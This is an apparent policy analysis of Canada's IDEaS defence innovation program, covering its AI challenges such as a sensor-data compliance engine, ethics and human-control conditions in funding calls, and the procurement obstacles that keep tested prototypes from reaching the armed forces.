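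The engine would sit between the sensors and the software that combines their data. Suppose a Canadian unit in a coalition headquarters is following a truck. A radio intercept, marked Secret and for Canadian eyes only, places the truck near a bridge at 14:02. A drone's thermal image, which Canada may share with its allies, shows a warm vehicle at the same spot. Before the software combines the two into one track on the coalition's screen, the engine checks the intercept's markings against its rules, which bar Canadian-only intercepts from shared products. It sends the intercept to a Canadian display, lets the thermal image through, and logs the source, the time, the rule and the action. This step doesn't need human approval because the rule was written in advance.

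A lookup like this needs no machine learning. AI becomes useful when data arrive without reliable markings and the software has to infer how sensitive they are, but it can infer wrongly. The Department of National Defence's list of actions includes restricting and downgrading data. Wrongly restricting an image delays an analyst, while wrongly downgrading one could reveal a source to people who should not know about it. The department requires the software to act without human approval whenever a predefined condition applies, and makes no exception for downgrading. Keeping a person in charge of downgrading would be safer, at least at first.

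The minimum requirements are much less demanding than the department's stated goal. An engine has to handle two types of sensor and information up to Protected B, a Canadian level for sensitive material below the national-security classifications. Signals intelligence is normally classified far higher. The goal also includes enforcing "legal constraints", but the department's list of essential features covers only classification rules and policy, so a firm could meet every essential requirement without encoding any law.

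The engine would serve traceability best of the AI Strategy's commitments. It must record where each piece of data came from and which rule the software applied, in a form that investigators can export. Explanations that an operator can read and a controlled way to override the software are desirable but not required. People would still have to make the harder judgments about whether the truck is a lawful target, whether the original marking was right and whether the sensor data are biased.

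DND will not supply data for the work, not even synthetic data. Each firm has to create or obtain its own, and may well test its engine on the kinds of conflict it thought of while building it. A shared set of invented but realistic records, with some deliberate labelling errors, would make a fairer test and need not contain secrets.

Funding follows the usual three steps for Competitive Projects. The tender notice from the Department of National Defence (DND) also mentions a "Component 3", whose budget and length the government would negotiate with the firm. The call closed on July 21, 2026, and DND has not announced any awards. DND describes the purpose as "to observe advancements in AI technology", a cautious aim for work it also calls a building block for every future fusion system.

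### Ethics, testing and human control in the calls

The public calls impose few conditions of this kind, and the conditions vary from call to call. In the 2018 challenge that Ecopia answered, the Department of National Defence wrote that "Proposals should address privacy and ethical concerns." The video challenge from the same round has no such sentence, although it was also about tracking people and modelling their normal behaviour. Both challenges came six years before the AI Strategy, so the department had no AI commitments of its own to pass on to applicants.

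Under the more detailed guide for the first-responder networks, evaluators score novelty, scientific quality, management, collaboration, the work plan and several other criteria. Applicants also earn points for Gender-Based Analysis Plus if they build it into the project, plan to collect the missing data, or show that they looked and found no issue. This analysis could catch a tool that works worse for some communities. No criterion covers AI ethics or human control. This is a gap because the Canadian Safety and Security Program gives large public demonstrations as one example of where better decision support is needed, and police use of AI at a protest raises questions about privacy and free assembly that a demographic analysis would not settle.

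Recent calls contain more such requirements, usually as technical features. Fast Forward requires explanations, and the Fusion Compliance Engine requires audit logs. A companion challenge from the Department of National Defence (DND), *Multi-modal AI for advanced situational decisions*, is for "explainable, and policy-aware" information about the battlefield. These features are easier to check than a general promise to be ethical. Testing requirements are still limited. The 2018 challenges called for low error rates and reliable alerts but set no threshold for either, and the Fusion Compliance Engine challenge sets no maximum rate of wrong decisions. DND could add stricter conditions to the winning firms' contracts.

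Most of the work on human control that IDEaS has funded is research. An earlier challenge, *Best of both worlds*, offered up to $200,000 for a first six months of work on trusted teams of people and autonomous systems in NORAD's command centres. The 2026 call on cognition and trust offers up to $1 million per network and about $4 million in total, until March 2028. The Department of National Defence worries that operators will trust AI too much, misuse it or ignore it when it is right. It wants a system that measures an operator's trust in real time and corrects it, for example by prompting a second look when the operator accepts advice too readily.

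This research is directly relevant to the rule that a person must stay in the loop for lethal force. However, DND will assign the researchers one adviser and give them no access to other staff or to its equipment, facilities or information. They will therefore have to study trust in military AI largely without military systems or the people who operate them.

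## From a tested prototype to military use

A firm that does well in an IDEaS Test Drive gets a good reference and useful feedback, but still has to find a customer. Other parts of the federal government decide what the forces need, how much they can spend and which supplier gets the contract.

### The steps between a test and a purchase

Suppose the army has tried software that monitors drone video and now wants it for all its surveillance units. It first writes a requirement. DND leads in determining what capabilities the forces need, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026). The army would have to specify how many video feeds the software must handle, how many false alerts operators can tolerate, and which aircraft and networks it must work with. The trial makes this easier because operators now know what to ask for. However, they tried only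 one product, and another firm's might work just as well.

DND then has to approve a project, which means comparing the options and estimating each one's lifetime cost. The licence may be a fairly small part of an AI product's cost. The army would also need computers at each site, people to label new images and time to retest the software after each update. Most of these costs can go unnoticed in a trial that uses only a few copies and has the supplier's engineers nearby.

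The next step is to find money, because IDEaS stops paying when the trial ends. The software then has to compete with ammunition, spare parts and everything else in the army's budget. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal spending, also approves funding for major projects. In *Defence Investment Incorporated*, the defence scholar Lagassé (2026) expects this step to survive the current reforms.

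The government can sign a contract only after that. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the central purchasing department, has historically run this stage. On larger contracts, the industry department can also require suppliers to invest in Canada. The government plans to raise the minimum contract value for this policy from $20 million to $25 million. A purchase the size of the $9 million MIST trial would be below both. Officials may hold a competition, and the firm that passed the trial would then have to bid against others. They can also buy from one supplier without a competition if no rival can meet the requirement, as the government proposed to do for its AI mapping software.

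After that, the army still has to install the software, get security approval for it and train people to use it. If the contract does not require the supplier to keep logs, explain alerts and report changes to the model, the army will have little leverage to get these things later. Contracting is therefore probably the most important stage for the AI Strategy's commitments on human control and traceability, and it happens outside IDEaS.

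The government agrees that the process is too slow, and the Defence Industrial Strategy attributes this to the division of the work among several departments, each with its own mandate and procedures. The delay is especially a problem for AI, since the version that soldiers tested may be obsolete by the time the government signs a contract.

### What Our North, Strong and Free changed

The Department of National Defence published Canada's current defence policy, *Our North, Strong and Free* (2024), in April of that year, a month after the AI Strategy. In it, the government predicts that AI will "fundamentally transform conventional military warfare" by speeding up decisions, recognizing targets and controlling autonomous systems. The government also expects hostile states and other groups to use AI for disinformation and cyber attacks.

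The plans for using AI are more modest than these predictions. In the section on digital transformation, the department promises AI-driven tools for managing data, along with analytical software and more cloud computing, partly so that it can hire people, screen them for security and share information faster. An annex on NORAD describes a more ambitious use, as part of a 2022 plan to spend $4.13 billion on command and communications. The plan includes a cloud-based command system with machine learning, but it also covers radios, Arctic satellites and a new operations centre, so the AI share could be small.

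The policy does not mention the AI Strategy or repeat its rule that a human must stay in the loop for lethal force. The closest it comes to a condition on adopting AI is a statement that Gender-Based Analysis Plus will inform the work. This safeguard is narrower than the strategy's because it would not determine who has to approve a strike.

The policy adds $8.1 billion over five years and $73 billion over 20, but its funding tables have no line for AI or digital transformation. They list items such as helicopters, missiles, ammunition, housing and childcare. The $150 million set aside over five years for more civilian staff could help, because the department wants those employees to speed up both digital work and purchasing. IDEaS struggles to get its products bought, so extra purchasing staff might help it more than extra research money.

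The department said procurement "takes too long in Canada and needs to be faster". Four federal departments and agencies had begun reviewing the rules and how DND defines requirements and approves projects. The department also promised to pilot Continuous Capability Sustainment. Small upgrades to ships, vehicles and aircraft often wait years for a major overhaul, and the pilot would add new technology during regular maintenance instead. This could suit AI well, because a firm with better object-detection software could supply it for an aircraft already in service without waiting for the air force to buy a new one.

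The policy does not mention IDEaS. Its chapter on strengthening the military's foundations, also published online as *Delivering on this Vision*, names two NATO schemes for innovators, an accelerator called DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund. The omission is more surprising in Annex B, which lists achievements since 2017 under the previous defence policy, because that policy created IDEaS. The annex covers patrol ships, fighter jets, cyber security and a new space division.

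The omission means that the policy announced no new way for the forces to buy what IDEaS had tested, but it was not a decision to abandon the program. Annex B is selective, and IDEaS signed 83 funding agreements in the following year. The policy's NORAD annex also promises money for "researchers, innovators and entrepreneurs" working on AI and other technologies, and IDEaS launched a contest on NORAD modernization seven months later.

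### Attempts to connect IDEaS to purchasing

IDEaS worked on this problem in 2024–25 with Public Services and Procurement Canada and the equipment-buying branch of the Department of National Defence (DND). DND says they explored more agile contracting and clearer routes to a possible acquisition. It calls these "important first steps", which seems fair. Its annual report does not identify a new type of contract, a purchasing budget or a product that reached the forces because of the work.

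In its February 2026 Defence Industrial Strategy, the government promised to "establish or strengthen innovative procurement pathways" within IDEaS and Innovative Solutions Canada so that the forces could quickly acquire new Canadian technology. This is the most direct official answer to the problem so far. The pathways would be especially useful if they let DND buy a product after a successful test without holding another competition.

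But the promise of IDEaS pathways applies only "where needed", has no deadline and does not describe what a pathway would consist of. The strategy ends with an annex of commitments, most of them assigned to particular departments and many with dates, but the pathways are not included. Its ten-year goals include having Canadian firms win 70 per cent of defence acquisitions and raising exports by 50 per cent, but the goal of accelerating purchases of successful Canadian research has no number.

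The government put the Defence Investment Agency, which it created in October 2025 inside Public Services and Procurement Canada, in charge of this work. The agency is supposed to bring military, industrial and purchasing decisions together. It could help IDEaS firms considerably if it treated a good trial as the start of a purchase, but it could also concentrate on submarines and aircraft and change nothing for small AI contracts.

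The agency's legal status was still unsettled in late 2026. The government first included legislation for the agency in a spring budget measure, then replaced that plan on October 6 with Bill C-40, according to the Canadian Press's *Liberals table bill to make Defence Investment Agency a Crown corporation* (2026). The bill would turn the agency into a state-owned company. Parliament was still examining it on November 24, the day after Stephen Fuhr, the junior minister for defence procurement, testified in committee (Lord, 2026, *Ottawa veut élargir le mandat de l'Agence d’investissement de la défense*).

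Lagassé thinks the bill improves on the spring version. As a Crown corporation, the agency could hire more freely and work outside the government's standard contracting rules. A new associate defence minister could direct it. Lagassé worries most about accountability, because ministers may blame an arm's-length corporation for wasted money.

The bill gives the government wide freedom to exempt purchases from competition, but on Lagassé's reading the agency could not grant an exemption itself. That authority appears to stay with the minister responsible for public works, though Lagassé is unsure and expects regulations to settle the question. If this reading is right and nothing changes, a firm leaving IDEaS could convince both its military users and the agency and still need a decision from another minister.

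By December 2026 the agency existed but lacked the independence the government wanted for it. It is unclear what, if anything, had changed for products coming out of IDEaS.

### Other routes for outside AI

BOREALIS, the new defence research bureau, has an initial $68.2 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, roughly a third of what IDEaS invested in 2024–25. Its job is to coordinate and speed up research on AI, quantum technology and cyber security, and to set up secure sites where university researchers with clearances can work alongside government and industry. IDEaS seeks answers to specific military problems, while BOREALIS is supposed to build teams and places for research that ordinary laboratories cannot do. The secure sites might ease the data problem outside AI developers have had, since a firm could work with sensitive records there without taking them away.

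The government promised that BOREALIS would have a detailed roadmap and a first round of funded research projects by the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether it met that deadline. IDEaS is running a call for secure research centres on BOREALIS's behalf, so some work is under way, but the call doesn't show that the roadmap is finished or that any projects have been chosen. In October, after the deadline, a policy forum was still discussing how to implement the strategy's innovation pillar. Its announcement, CSPC's *Accelerating Innovation* (2026), describes turning research into defence products as "a persistent challenge" for Canada.

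**Innovative Solutions Canada** serves federal departments in general, so a firm can use it to test a product with a civilian agency or with the military. The Prime Minister's Office lists it among the programs that will share an initial $656.9 million for developing and commercializing defence and dual-use (civilian and military) technology. The strategy promises it the same new procurement pathways as IDEaS, which suggests that firms in both programs face much the same difficulty.

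**DIANA**, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, is NATO's program for helping young companies develop technology for the alliance. Its North American regional office is in Halifax. DIANA differs from IDEaS mainly in its audience. A Canadian start-up in DIANA works on problems that several allies share and can meet customers outside Canada, which is useful because the CAF is a small market. This also means that another country's military may be the first to adopt a Canadian product. The two programs don't really compete, and IDEaS has invited Canadian participants in DIANA to its own showcase.

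**The NATO Innovation Fund** is a venture capital fund that buys stakes in companies it expects to grow. In April 2024, Canada promised to join, and on November 21, 2026, it became the fund's 25th member and the first in North America. Canada is contributing more than $100 million, close to the $107 million over 20 years that its defence policy had set aside. According to the Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026), Canadian innovators gain access to more than €1 billion in capital, though they must compete for it with firms from the other member countries. AI is among the fund's priorities.

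An investment from the fund could keep an AI firm in business between a successful trial and its first large contract, which IDEaS is poorly suited to do. But investors also want to see sales, so more capital will not help much if the military remains slow to buy. Ari Jónsson, the fund's president, said when Canada joined that "the next step is accelerating their adoption", referring to technologies from start-ups across the alliance.

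**Direct purchase** bypasses the innovation programs. DND can buy finished AI software, or get AI as part of a larger system such as an aircraft or a command network. The Defence Industrial Strategy makes this route more attractive for Canadian companies by listing AI and autonomous systems among the country's "sovereign capabilities". The government intends to direct new purchases in these areas to Canadian firms, using a national security exception if necessary. A company with a mature product may reasonably pursue one of these contracts instead of applying to IDEaS.

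The strategy emphasizes control over such software, but mainly in the sense that Canada should be able to repair and update it without a foreign supplier's permission. It adds no rules on testing AI or keeping people involved in AI decisions. A Canadian-owned targeting system could therefore meet every industrial goal in the strategy without giving its operator a real chance to question a recommendation.

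### Evidence on adoption

Adoption is the program's weak point, according to both official and independent accounts. In its 2023 evaluation of IDEaS, the Department of National Defence examined how far the challenges had produced solutions that benefited the defence and security community. Later that year, Reevely (2023) reported in *National Defence’s IDEaS program nurtures military tech that the military doesn’t buy* that an internal audit, most likely this evaluation, had found a serious flaw in the program, which had no mechanism for the military to buy the tools it helped create.

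The Department of National Defence's own summary in its *Program evaluation* is more favourable. The department concludes that IDEaS is still relevant, has engaged small firms and universities effectively, and has helped to advance a range of solutions, though it acknowledges "varying levels of success". The two accounts are compatible, because a program can be good at finding and developing technology while the organization around it remains bad at buying the results.

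Companies made similar complaints when the government consulted them on the Defence Industrial Strategy. They said innovation programs were poorly connected to long-term, large-scale procurement. They also said applications took a lot of work, especially for small firms, and often did not lead to a chance to sell to the CAF. Some firms could not get security clearances until they had a contract, which kept them out of early research on classified problems. Companies also complained about low funding caps, which IDEaS has addressed by raising its ceiling for Competitive Projects. These complaints covered federal innovation programs in general, so IDEaS may do better or worse than average.

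The companies' most useful proposal was to let the government buy a successful technology at the end of a challenge without making the firm compete again. They also wanted the government to have quick ways to buy prototypes, and pointed out that a sale to their own government would give them credibility with foreign buyers.

There are good reasons not to make such purchases automatic. A Test Drive usually shows whether one product works, but gives little evidence of whether it is the best or cheapest available. AI also improves quickly, and competitors had had six years to catch up by the time the Ecopia and MIST trials ended. A sensible compromise would be to include an option to buy in the trial contract, with a price and minimum performance agreed in advance. The military could then buy quickly if the product met the standard and look elsewhere if it did not. It would also have to publish,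 or at least write down, what counts as success.

The 2024–25 IDEaS annual report does not give an adoption rate. The closest figure from the Department of National Defence is the number of technologies that have become ready for testing, which is more than 20. The department also describes the IDEaS Marketplace, a May 2024 event where 135 innovators met potential military users and showed 48 solutions. It reports that 84 per cent of exhibitors were satisfied, but does not say whether any of them made a sale.

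The evidence that AI products were purchased is thin, consisting only of the notice about Ecopia's software and the supplier's own statement about MIST. Neither supports an estimate for the whole program. Both products are among its most advanced AI projects, so the typical project has probably progressed less.

A low rate would not necessarily mean that IDEaS had failed. Some of its money pays for early research that should not lead to a purchase for years, and a trial that exposes a bad product saves the military from buying it. A single percentage for all projects would therefore be misleading. A better measure would count how many products from completed Test Drives DND bought within, say, two years and how many it rejected, with the reasons. DND could publish most of this without the classified details.

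The program's managers do not dispute the problem. Philippe Hébert, the director general responsible for IDEaS, calls moving innovations into use its "number one priority" and points to the work with the purchasing departments. His answer is partly reasonable, since IDEaS cannot rewrite federal contracting rules or increase the army's budget. However, it could refuse to start a Test Drive until a military unit had identified a possible source of money for a purchase. This would probably reduce the number of trials but increase the share that have a buyer at the end.

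Military purchasing shows some signs of getting faster. Sali (2026), in *Ottawa firms see signs that defence procurement reforms are paying off*, found companies in the capital more confident that the government was serious about reform. That is encouraging for Canadian AI firms, but the evidence covers military procurement as a whole, and a faster system could just as easily favour firms that never went through IDEaS.
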